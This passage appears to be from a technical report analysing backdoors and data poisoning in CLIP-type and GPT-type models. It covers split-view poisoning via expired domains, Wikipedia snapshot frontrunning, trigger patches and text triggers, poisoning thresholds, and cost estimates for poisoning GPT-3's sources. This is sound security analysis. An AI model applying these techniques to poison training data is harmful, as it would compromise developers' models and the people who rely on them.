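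Developers of new systems are moving away from CLIP, and many now use SigLIP, which Google released in 2023. Like CLIP, SigLIP learns from image-text pairs, but its loss treats each combination of image and caption as a separate yes-or-no question. Google's Gemma 3, DeepSeek's Janus-Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, all from 2025, use image encoders from the SigLIP family. DeepSeek used CLIP in a document-reading model in October 2025 but replaced it in the next version in January 2026. Black Forest Labs dropped CLIP's text encoder from FLUX.2.

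Google trained SigLIP separately, so a backdoor in CLIP's weights would not carry over to systems built on SigLIP. But many developers share the SigLIP checkpoint too, so the dependence has moved to it. Older models also stay in use for a long time. According to The AI Wire, no model released in 2026 had reached the 25 most downloaded by August.

### How people reused GPT-3

Because OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights, applications had to call the model on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI reported in March 2021 that more than 300 applications were using it. A backdoor in the hosted model would have reached all of them at once. It would have remained intact in any application that prompted the model without fine-tuning it.

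The versions that OpenAI fine-tuned for customers also stayed on its servers, so they don't appear in any family tree on Hugging Face. These versions could have inherited any part of a backdoor that survived fine-tuning. Bommasani and colleagues noted a further risk in requiring customers to upload all their data to OpenAI for both fine-tuning and ordinary use. A dishonest provider could have misused that data without any backdoor.

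Other developers trained their own models on text that GPT-3 produced. In 2023, researchers at Stanford used a later model in the GPT-3 series to generate 52,000 instructions and answers. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on these examples to make Alpaca. Alpaca therefore started with LLaMA's weights and learned to imitate the GPT-3 model's answers.

A backdoor doesn't transfer well to a model trained on another model's outputs, because the new model can learn only from behaviour that appears in those outputs. If a trigger phrase turned up in one exchange in a million, the chance that Alpaca's 52,000 training exchanges would include it even once would be about 5%. If it turned up in one in a thousand, there would be about 52 examples, perhaps enough for Alpaca to learn something from. But a trigger that common would also activate the backdoor for ordinary customers, who might report it. A backdoor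 in LLaMA's weights would have been more likely to reach Alpaca.

### Working out the reach

We can estimate how many systems a backdoor would affect by multiplying three quantities:

$$R = D \times h \times m$$

Here $D$ is the number of systems derived from the model, $h$ is the share of them that inherit a working backdoor, and $m$ is the share of those backdoored systems that ever receive an input containing the trigger.

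We can compare ViT-B/32 with two little-used conversions of CLIP that let it run in a web browser. Hugging Face's *clip-vit-large-patch14*, a conversion of the larger CLIP model, had 8,950 downloads in a month, and Hugging Face's *clip-vit-base-patch32*, a user's conversion of the smaller one, had 30. Nobody knows how many working systems these downloads represent, so we assume one for every 1,000 monthly downloads. We also assume that fine-tuning removes the backdoor from half the systems built on the official model, that people run the conversions unchanged, and that 1% of affected systems encounter the trigger.

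| | Downloads in a month | $D$ | $h$ | $m$ | Expected reach $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official ViT-B/32 | 23,734,261 | 23,734 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 119 |
| Conversion of ViT-L/14 | 8,950 | 9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| User's conversion of ViT-B/32 | 30 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |

On these assumptions, a backdoor in the official model reaches about 1,300 times as many systems as one in the larger conversion. If 99% of the official model's downloads come from automated processes and the conversion's downloads are all genuine, the official model's reach falls to 1.2, about 13 times the conversion's. The official model still reaches more systems, but how many more depends on the share of downloads that are automated, which nobody has measured.

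The value of $D$ also depends on when the attacker inserts the backdoor. If it was in CLIP from the beginning, $D$ includes every copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and every LLaVA model. If someone altered OpenAI's file today, $D$ would include only systems built from later downloads, because existing systems already have their own copies of the weights.

The attacker has some control over $m$. Anyone can type a trigger into a public chatbot or upload a marked picture to an image assistant. In a private system the attacker may have to wait for an ordinary user to supply the trigger by accident, so $m$ would be much lower. An attacker targeting one victim doesn't need a large $R$, and might prefer an obscure model if the victim uses it.

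Bommasani and colleagues warn that a system and its safeguard could fail together if they share a model, a risk that counting affected systems doesn't capture. Stable Diffusion 1.5's generator uses CLIP's text encoder, and the filter for sexual images that comes with it uses CLIP's image encoder. If a generator and its filter each failed independently on 1% of requests, both would fail on one request in 10,000. But an attacker who had altered both encoders might make the generator and filter fail together whenever the trigger appeared.

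### Whether popularity also protects a model

Bommasani and colleagues also consider how sharing a model could improve security. They call a widely shared software layer a security "choke point", because a defence added there can protect everything built on top. The layer's maintainer can usually spend far more on defending it than the developer of any one application can.

CLIP's official release has some of this protection. The public history of OpenAI's *clip-vit-base-patch32* lists only 15 changes since 2021 and, as of April 2026, none in about two years. A new weights file would therefore stand out, and anyone with an older copy could compare the two. Security companies also scan CLIP models. Palo Alto Networks lists a scan of ViT-B/32 in November 2025, and Protect AI's *openai / clip-vit-large-patch14* covers each version of the larger model, though it marks two as never scanned. A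 scan for malicious code would still miss a backdoor in the weights.

An attacker who wants to alter a checkpoint therefore has to weigh reach against difficulty. Taking over OpenAI's account is presumably much more than 13 times as hard as backdooring one's own conversion of CLIP. If automated downloads account for most of the official model's lead in downloads, the conversion may be the better target. A popular repackager might be better still, because it has many users and possibly weaker defences than OpenAI. Uploading a fake or altered model requires no access to anyone else's account.

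These protections do little against a backdoor that was in the model from the start. The file's history would show no tampering, and comparing copies would not reveal the backdoor because every copy would contain it. Having many users helps if one of them happens to supply the trigger and notices the result, but a rare trigger makes that unlikely.

A downloaded model is also much harder to withdraw than a hosted one. OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models in January 2024, and every application that used them had to switch models. OpenAI could replace CLIP's official file, but the copies inside Stable Diffusion and LLaVA would keep working, and their users might never hear that anything was wrong.

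## Poisoning the image-text data that CLIP-type models learn from

A backdoor in a model from the start can reach more systems than one added to a copy later, but an outsider can put it there only through the training data. Most research on data poisoning assumed that an attacker could do this and measured the effect. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an attacker would get examples into a dataset of hundreds of millions of web images, and found that it would have cost about $60 for some of the best-known datasets.

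### Datasets that are lists of links

OpenAI never released CLIP's training data, so most people who train similar models use LAION's collections, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). LAION built the largest of these, LAION-5B, from the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies public websites. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) describes how LAION extracted the link to each image along with its alt text, a description that web pages supply for people who can't see the picture. Anyone with a website can therefore publish an image with false alt text and hope that LAION collects it.

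That may not work, because Common Crawl may never visit the page. LAION also used CLIP to filter out images that didn't match their captions well enough, so it would probably have dropped a photo of a dog with a caption about basketball.

An attacker can avoid both problems by waiting until the dataset is published. LAION distributes links and captions but not the pictures, which would take up hundreds of terabytes and raise copyright issues. Anyone training on the dataset downloads the images from the original sites, perhaps years later, and whoever controls a site by then can supply a different picture. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning because the maintainer and the person training the model see different images at the same address.

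Sites are often easy to take over, because owners let their domain names expire and anyone can then register them. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets to see which had expired and which were for sale. The table gives their results for four of the datasets, with the percentages for sale converted into numbers of images. COYO-700M is a list from the Korean company Kakao, similar to LAION's, and Conceptual Captions is a smaller one from Google.

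| Dataset | Image links | On expired domains | Images an attacker could control for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 232,000 | at least 7 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 747,000 | at least 5 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 204,000 | at least 10 |
| Conceptual Captions | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 2,600 | at least 29 |

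By buying the cheapest domains, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M for $60 a year. That is about 41,000 images at roughly 0.15 cents each. New datasets are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release, domains hosting 0.1% of its images were already for sale for under $1,000.

The attack only affects people who download the images after the domain changes hands. To count these downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset, served no images from them, and logged the requests. They counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains and at least half of its requests there were for images in the dataset. Even so, they found more than 800 downloads over six months that they could have poisoned.

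They also checked whether anyone had already carried out this attack, by looking for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. They found one in Conceptual Captions, owned by a speculator who was showing advertisements, and none in LAION-400M. But 183 million of LAION-400M's images had changed in some way by August 2022, and they inspected only a few thousand of the domains involved, so they could have missed a small attack.

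*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes a protest on the art site ArtStation, where users openly tried to taint the training data of future image generators by uploading pictures that read "NoAI". They weren't hiding a trigger, but the protest shows that some people have a motive to interfere with such data.

Split-view poisoning threatens the CLIP-type models that other developers train from public lists, including LAION's own, but not OpenAI's finished CLIP.

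### Snapshots on a predictable schedule

Attackers can also poison training data through Wikipedia. Developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia publishes twice a month, not on the live site. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a false edit that is present when the snapshot process copies an article stays in that snapshot permanently.

The process copies articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. A malicious edit fails if it comes after the copy, or so long before it that an editor has time to revert it. Allowing for both, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. Across the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and their estimates ignore bans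 and limits on how fast one account can edit, so an attacker could not reach these percentages in practice and would more realistically target a few well-chosen articles.

This attack, called frontrunning, matters more for language models. GPT-3's training text included English Wikipedia, though any attack on GPT-3 would have had to come before OpenAI collected the text. Some image datasets also link to pictures in Wikipedia articles.

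### The fixes and what they cost

After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of LAION-400M, the three parts of LAION-5B, and two versions of Conceptual Captions began to publish a cryptographic hash of every image. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. When the check is on, the program discards any image that differs from the original by even one byte.

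Checking images against their original hashes works against split-view poisoning, but it discards many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed, and websites often resize or re-compress their images. A looser fingerprint that tolerates small changes would keep many of the harmless ones, but an attacker can design an image to match it.

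LAION-400M made its hashes optional because, as Carlini and colleagues put it, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one." Three datasets released after their paper first appeared had no hashes.

The reviewers accepted the paper but objected that the attack succeeds only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it reveals no new kind of weakness. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks. Both points seem right. The flaw is ordinary and has a known remedy, but integrity checks protect only people who are willing to lose some images.

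Maintainers can avoid the trade-off by storing the images themselves. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset whose creators keep their own archive for this reason. Keeping an archive is easier when the images are out of copyright.

Neither hashes nor archives help if the data was poisoned before LAION collected it. A hash only confirms that the image is the one the maintainer saw, so if a pair was already poisoned when it passed the filter, its image will still match the hash.

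The researchers suggested copying Wikipedia articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day so that editors could correct it. They estimated that editors revert about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the problem, but the paper does not report any change to the schedule.

### Why a false caption differs from a false label

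The attacker has to get examples into the training data, and those examples have to change the model in the way the attacker wants. In *BadNets*, the attacker relabelled stop signs as speed-limit signs, and the detector learned that label directly. CLIP has no fixed labels, and its users write their own class descriptions after training. The attacker can only try to move an image's embedding and hope that the nearest description is the one they want.

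Even the embedding is hard to steer. Write $f(x)$ for the embedding of image $x$ and $g(c)$ for the embedding of caption $c$. Training on the pair raises the similarity

$$s = f(x)\cdot g(c)$$

Training can bring a paired image and caption together by moving either one towards the other. The loss treats the two symmetrically, so it does not favour moving the image, which is the change the attacker needs. If the attacker repeatedly pairs a photo of a dog with one caption about basketball, training might move that caption towards dogs and leave the photo where it was. A user's description, such as "a photo of a basketball", might hardly be affected.

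Carlini and Terzis, who had worked on this problem two years before they helped to write the paper on web-scale datasets, solved it by varying the captions. They paired the chosen image $x'$ with every caption in a set $C$ of captions about the target class:

$$\mathcal{P} = \{(x', c) : c \in C\}$$

With 100 such captions, one pass through the data pulls the image towards basketball 100 times but pulls each caption towards the image only once. Carlini and Terzis argue that moving the one image is therefore a simpler solution than moving all the captions. The clean data probably help the attacker too. Thousands of real basketball captions use the same words and keep those words near pictures of basketballs, while the chosen photo appears only in the poisoned examples, so no clean example counteracts its move towards basketball.

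To plant a backdoor, they also varied the images. Each poisoned pair combined a different picture, marked with the same small patch, with a caption about the target class. The patch was the only thing the pictures had in common, so training linked it to the target.

Contrastive models also have a larger gap between their results on training data and new data than ordinary classifiers do. This suggests that they memorise more, which helps an attacker who can insert only a few examples.

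### Three images in three million

In the targeted attack, Carlini and Terzis tried to make the model assign a randomly chosen photograph to a randomly chosen class from ImageNet's 1,000. They trained on the three million image-text pairs in Conceptual Captions, using a ResNet-50 as the image encoder. With three poisoned pairs, the attack succeeded in 40% of 32 trained models. Given the small sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 58%, but even the low end is far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing.

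An attack that used 15 poisoned pairs in a set of 15 million image-text pairs from the photo site Flickr succeeded 20% of the time. An earlier attack on models that learn partly from unlabelled images needed to poison 0.1% of the data, a share a thousand times as large.

The backdoor attack needed more poisoned pairs. With 300 of them, or 0.01% of the data, it succeeded about 50% of the time in zero-shot classification. The trigger was a checkerboard of 16 by 16 pixels in the top left corner, covering about 0.5% of the picture. None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate on ordinary images.

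Even odds might be plenty for someone who can upload many pictures to a content filter and only needs some to get through.

The results also depended on how the victim used the model. Carlini and Terzis tested both zero-shot classification and a linear classifier trained on the embeddings of 50,000 labelled images. The targeted attack fooled either both or neither. However, the backdoor sometimes fooled zero-shot classification but not the linear classifier on the same model, and Carlini and Terzis had no explanation for this. Training on clean labelled images may teach the classifier to rely on parts of the embedding that the trigger doesn't change. Many of CLIP's users train another model on its embeddings, and these results suggest that some of them would be safer than the 50% figure implies.

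### A cheaper measure of success

Measuring one success rate took 32 trained models, so Carlini and Terzis devised a steadier measure, the backdoor z-score, that needed only eight. It compares how similar pictures are to one another with and without the trigger:

$$z = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{trigger}} - \bar{s}_{\text{ordinary}}}{\sigma_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

$\bar{s}_{\text{trigger}}$ is the average cosine similarity between two random images that both carry the trigger, $\bar{s}_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the average for two random images without it, and $\sigma_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the standard deviation of the ordinary similarities. In a backdoored model, two unrelated images with the trigger patch had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.1 for ordinary images. Carlini and Terzis describe this as five standard deviations higher than expected.

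Their printed formula divides by the variance, which must be a slip for the standard deviation. A gap of 0.68 equals five standard deviations, so the standard deviation is about 0.136 and the variance about 0.0185. Dividing by the variance would give a score of 37, but their reported scores for individual models run from about 0 to 6.

The z-score is an imperfect measure of attack success. A high score means that pictures with the trigger have moved close together, so the model will probably give them all the same label, but that label may not be the one the attacker chose. Carlini and Terzis treat a high score as nearly equivalent to a successful attack. This is reasonable when every poisoned caption is about the same class, but the scaling results below depend on this assumption.

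They found that larger models are easier to backdoor. An image model with one million weights never learned the backdoor. With five million, the score was 5.4 in some runs and 0.3 in others. With 30 million, it was always between 5.1 and 5.9. The image encoder in CLIP's ViT-L/14 has about 300 million weights, so if the trend continues, its size won't protect it.

The position of the patch also mattered. With only 75 poisoned images, a patch that was always in the same corner gave a score of 2.5, while a patch in random positions had almost no effect. Above 300 images, random positions worked much better, and the trigger worked anywhere in the picture. A sticker on a real object will rarely appear in the same corner of every photograph, so an attacker who wants a physical trigger probably needs the larger number of poisoned images. Patches as small as 4 by 4 pixels had some effect, and patches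 larger than 16 by 16 were not clearly better.

### Whether the number or the share matters

An attacker targeting CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs would need a few hundred poisoned images if the attack's success depends on their number, and tens of thousands if it depends on their share of the dataset.

Carlini and Terzis tested how dataset size affects a backdoor by shrinking the dataset. With 300 poisoned examples, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the dataset had 50,000 image-text pairs or three million. They concluded that once the number of poisoned examples passes a threshold, enlarging the dataset does not weaken the attack.

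Their results with 75 poisoned examples make that conclusion less secure. The backdoor stayed strong in datasets of up to about a million pairs, then weakened at two and three million. A minimum share of poisoned data would explain both findings equally well. The share was always at least 0.0075% when the backdoor stayed strong, and the backdoor weakened at 0.00375%. At 400 million pairs, a minimum between those two values would mean 15,000 to 30,000 poisoned images.

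Researchers have tested only targeted poisoning at full scale. Carlini and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 on all of LAION-400M, assuming an attacker who buys expired domains and can therefore replace images but not their captions. For each of ten target classes, they found 1,000 captions naming the class among the images an attacker could have controlled by spending $1,000 on domains. In their own copy of the dataset, they replaced the images for those captions with one unrelated picture per class. The trained model gave six of the ten pictures the attacker's label. In the same training run, they tried to make Stable Diffusion's filter for sexual images reject ten harmless pictures, and succeeded with nine.

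So an attacker can poison a model at CLIP's scale without writing a single caption, though the test covered chosen pictures and not backdoors.

The test also suggests that the poisoned share of the dataset matters. Each target needed 1,000 images, over 300 times as many as the three that worked 40% of the time on Conceptual Captions, while the dataset was only about 136 times as large. The comparison is loose because the captions, the encoder and the number of trials all differed, but it apparently isn't known whether a handful of images would be enough for a dataset of this size.

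This affects how useful the $60 estimate is to someone who wants a backdoor. That money bought 0.01% of LAION-400M with its existing captions, but a backdoor needs captions about one target. If it took 15,000 to 30,000 such images, then 7% to 15% of all the images available for $1,000 would need captions about the same thing, and few subjects are that common. If 300 were enough, almost any everyday object would do. An attacker who publishes new pages before the data is collected can write any captions, but then has to get the pages collected and past the filter.

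### Stronger attacks since 2021

Attackers can partly make up for using fewer poisoned captions by writing better ones. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on a million image-text pairs and attacked 24 chosen images with 35 poisoned captions each. The attack worked on 15 images with captions from an earlier method, and on 23 with their own captions, which they selected and rewrote so that even the background details suited the target class.

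The new captions were also more fluent than ordinary web captions, by the standard measure of how predictable a text is. A filter that looked for garbled or unnatural text would have been more likely to remove clean examples than poisoned ones. *TraceGuard* (2026), a paper on filtering such data, likewise distinguishes a pair's quality from its harmful influence, since a poisoned pair can look plausible.

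Yao and colleagues also put triggers in the text. They used 100 poisoned pairs to teach a model to associate a rare nonsense word with boats. When they added the word to an unrelated search query, the top result was a boat 93% of the time, up from 0.4% in a model without the attack. With an ordinary sentence as the trigger, "Please return high-quality results," the rate was 99%. People might well type something like that by accident, which would activate the backdoor more often but also make it more likely to be discovered.

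Unlike image backdoors, text triggers could also reach the prompts of image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion 2 switched to a text encoder trained on LAION's data, the kind that outsiders can tamper with. Yao and colleagues tested image search and classification but not image generators, so it is unknown whether the trigger would work on them.

Other work brings the success rate close to 100%, but assumes a more powerful attacker. *BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 99.99% with a trigger that looks like a QR code, and 65% in tests with physical triggers. The attack inserts a phrase about the target into each image's original caption instead of replacing the caption, so the text still partly matches the picture. This should make the pair harder to filter out than one whose caption doesn't match the image at all.

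Liang and colleagues' attack poisons 0.3% of the data, 30 times the share that Carlini and Terzis used. In LAION-400M that would be 1.2 million images, about six times the lowest estimate of how many $1,000 would buy. Liang and colleagues also let the attacker control the training, which no web publisher can do. The 99.99% figure is therefore better evidence of what a dishonest developer, or someone who releases a poisoned model, could achieve than of what an outsider with a few websites could.

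A trigger can be an ordinary object in a photograph, such as a dog or a surfboard, which leaves no odd patch for anyone to find. Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) used triggers of this kind in *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*. Their attacker controlled the training of models that write about pictures, but the paper cites a similar data-poisoning attack on CLIP.

There is also some evidence that newer encoders are vulnerable. In *Perturb and Recover*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) used poisoned data to backdoor CLIP models with Vision Transformers, as well as SigLIP, so the weakness isn't limited to small ResNets or to CLIP's exact loss. To save computation, they fine-tuned pretrained models on the poisoned data. Backdooring a model this way is far easier than planting a backdoor that persists through pretraining on 400 million other pairs.

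## Poisoning the text that GPT-type models learn from

Researchers don't yet know whether a backdoor in a CLIP-type model depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the dataset. They have tested this more thoroughly on language models, where most of the evidence suggests that it depends on the number. If the same holds for a model like GPT-3, a few hundred documents among 300 billion tokens of text might be enough to plant a simple backdoor.

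### Where GPT-3's text came from

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on text from five sources. Brown and colleagues explain that it sampled the sources it considered better more often than it would have based on size alone. In the table, "passes" is the average number of times training went through a source.

| Source | Tokens available | Share of training | Passes | Could an outsider add text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
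| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 60% | 0.44 | Yes, by publishing a web page |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 22% | 2.9 | Yes, through a link on Reddit |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 8% | 1.9 | Unclear |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 8% | 0.43 | Unclear |
| English Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% | 3.4 | Yes, by editing an article |

The number of passes over each dataset should equal the tokens drawn from it during training divided by the tokens it contains. Common Crawl supplied 60% of the 300 billion training tokens, or 180 billion, which is 0.44 passes over its 410 billion tokens. The same calculation for WebText2 gives 3.5 passes, but the printed figure is 2.9, and rounding can't explain a gap that large. The calculations below use the printed figure.

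Outsiders could write to three of the five sources, which supplied about 85% of the training text. Common Crawl was the easiest to write to but also the most heavily filtered. OpenAI took 41 monthly snapshots of it from 2016 to 2019, kept the pages that most resembled a set of high-quality texts, and removed near-duplicates. This reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes.

OpenAI relied on Reddit's users to select the pages in WebText2. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, describes the dataset as 20.3 million pages from links posted on Reddit by October 2018 that had earned at least three "karma" (roughly, votes for minus votes against). An attacker with a few Reddit accounts could have supplied those votes. Anyone could have added text through Wikipedia if their edit was still in place when the snapshot process copied the article. Brown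 and colleagues describe the two book collections only as "internet-based", so it's hard to tell whether an attacker could have added their own book.

There is no known case of anyone poisoning GPT-3, though outsiders can't check, because OpenAI never published the text.

### A share of the data, or a number of documents

Suppose a backdoor needs a fixed share $s$ of the training text. If there are $D$ tokens of text and each poisoned document has $\ell$ tokens, the attacker needs

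$$n=\frac{sD}{\ell}$$

documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, point out that earlier pretraining experiments gave the attacker a share of this kind, such as 0.1%. With documents of 1,680 tokens, the average length in their own experiments, 0.1% of GPT-3's training text is about 179,000 documents. For Qwen3-1.7B, which learned from 36 trillion tokens, it is 21 million. On this view, developers become safer simply by collecting more text.

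If the backdoor instead needs a fixed number of documents, training on more text doesn't protect the model. It may even make the attack easier, since collecting from more of the web gives the attacker more places to put the same few documents.

### The experiment with 72 models

Souly and colleagues, who came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. For each of the eight combinations of size and data, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, and they repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

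A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. From such documents a model can learn that nonsense follows the trigger. To measure this, the researchers used perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right)$$

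Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 prompts, with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the output's perplexity by more than 50. A perplexity of 10 means that each token was about as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely ones.

The rise was above 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The experiments included no number in between, so the threshold for this backdoor could be anywhere from just over 100 to 250 documents.

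For the largest model, which learned from 260 billion tokens, the poisoned share was tiny:

$$250\times 1{,}680=420{,}000\qquad\qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260\times10^{9}}\approx 0.00016\%$$

For the 600-million-weight model with its standard 12 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.0035%.

Attacks with 100 documents failed even in the smallest dataset, of 6 billion tokens, where those documents made up 0.0028% of the text. That is 17 times the share that worked on the largest model, so no single minimum share can explain both results.

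The models grew along with the datasets, which makes the result harder to interpret. Larger models learn more from each example, and Souly and colleagues suggest that this may cancel out the dilution by clean text. The runs on half and double the data separate the two effects by holding the model's size fixed. The attack worked about equally well across these runs, but they cover only a fourfold range of data.

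Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, where the amount of poisoned text predicted the effect much better than its share of the training data did. They planted a preference, such as for Boeing over Airbus, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. The preference had no trigger, so it wasn't a backdoor. They report results by share, but we can calculate the amounts because every model was trained on about 40 tokens per weight. With about 260,000 poisoned tokens, the smallest model chose the attacker's preferred option 9.5 percentage points more often than a clean model did. With about 284,000, a model eleven times larger shifted by 11.1 points, although its poisoned share was a tenth as large. At ten times those amounts, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points.

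### Other behaviours need other numbers

To see whether the pattern depended on gibberish, Souly and colleagues tried a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. They used Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints from many stages of training, and resumed training the 6.9-billion-weight version from its halfway point. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed, whether those examples made up 0.1% or 5% of the new data.

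The model also needed more poisoned examples in total when the researchers packed more of them into each training batch. They suspect that learning the backdoor takes a certain number of separate updates to the weights, so a hundred examples in one batch teach less than a hundred spread over many. In another test, with batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, the model learned the backdoor in about four batches. At 1,024 examples per batch, that is roughly 4,100 examples, far more than 250. The number was about the same early, midway and late in Pythia's original training.

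They found the same dependence on number in fine-tuning, where the attacker would have to tamper with a smaller and usually private dataset. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. The curve they fitted to these results is

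$$\text{ASR}=0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where ASR is the attack success rate as a fraction, $n$ the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, reaching 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data could produce a different formula, so it's best read as a summary of their runs.

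The closest model to GPT-3 that they could attack was its successor GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, the switch to German succeeded over 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, mattered more than the amount of clean data. In the smallest dataset, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

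The number of poisoned examples needed can also be much higher. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-weight Qwen3 model 161 times to plant a backdoor in how it calls outside software. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples worked, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000. This confirms that the number matters more than the share, at least over the fourfold range of clean data tested, but the figure of 250 clearly does not hold for every backdoor.

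The share still matters to someone who wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on randomly corrupted text and measured how much the perplexity of clean text rose. The relative rise $\Delta$ roughly followed a power law in the poisoned share $\varepsilon$:

$$\Delta\approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

A vandal must therefore poison more documents as the dataset grows. If the law also holds when poisoned documents are a very small share of the data, which the researchers did not test, this growth helps an attacker who wants to plant a backdoor. A fixed number of poisoned documents becomes a smaller share of a larger dataset, so they do less damage to ordinary performance while the backdoor still works.

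### 250 documents in GPT-3's mixture

The same 250 documents would have had very different effects on GPT-3 depending on which source they were in, because training used some sources much more often than others. If training goes through each document $e$ times on average, 250 documents produce $250e$ exposures. That would have been $250\times3.4=850$ exposures in Wikipedia but $250\times0.44=110$ in Common Crawl, where more than half of the text was never used in training.

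| Source | Exposures from 250 documents | Documents needed for 250 exposures | Documents needed for 0.1% of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 110 | 568 | 406,000 |
| WebText2 | 725 | 86 | 62,000 |
| Wikipedia | 850 | 74 | 53,000 |

If Souly and colleagues' threshold applied to GPT-3, 250 poisoned documents in Common Crawl would probably have failed, since they would have produced about 110 exposures, close to the 100 that failed in their experiment. Random sampling would almost always have given between 95 and 125 exposures, so luck would hardly have helped the attacker. The same documents in Wikipedia or WebText2, which strangers could write to, would have produced exposures well above the threshold because OpenAI gave those sources extra weight to improve quality.

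The calculation treats repeated exposures to one document as equal to single exposures to different documents. Souly and colleagues used different documents, and a model that repeatedly processes the same page may memorise it without learning the general rule. But Graf and colleagues' results suggest that repetition can work. They drew all the poison for each preference from only 40 short texts, which must have recurred many times, and the preference still showed up on questions that weren't among the 40. Packing several exposures into one update would not have been a problem for the attacker either, because GPT-3's training took about 94,000 updates and 850 exposures scattered at random would nearly all have fallen in separate ones.

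It also assumes that the documents got into the dataset. OpenAI kept about 1.3% of its Common Crawl text by size. If poisoned pages had survived at that rate, the attacker would have needed to publish about 45,000 to get 568 into the dataset. Well-written pages would have survived more often than average, and pages of random tokens presumably much less often. The attacker would have needed only 74 Wikipedia articles, but would have had to time each edit to the snapshot. WebText2 looks like the best target of the three, since 86 pages with a few Reddit votes each could have stayed online for years with no editor to remove them.

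### Beyond 13 billion weights

Nobody has tested the threshold on a model as large as GPT-3, which has more than 13 times as many weights as the largest model in the experiment. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, only about 15% more than that model's 260 billion, so any doubt about whether the result applies to GPT-3 concerns its number of weights.

GPT-3's size could make it easier or harder to backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens with the same share of poison, and their attack worked better as the models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion weights. But developers usually train larger models with lower learning rates, and in the fine-tuning tests on GPT-3.5-turbo, a lower rate meant that more poisoned examples were needed. OpenAI trained GPT-3 at 60% of the learning rate it used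 for the 13-billion-weight version. It isn't clear which effect would be stronger at 175 billion weights.

For many recent models, the uncertainty is about the amount of training data. Qwen3-1.7B is well within the range of model sizes that Souly and colleagues tested, but its 36 trillion training tokens are 138 times as many as in their largest dataset. Their evidence that clean text doesn't dilute the backdoor at a fixed model size covers only a fourfold range of dataset sizes.

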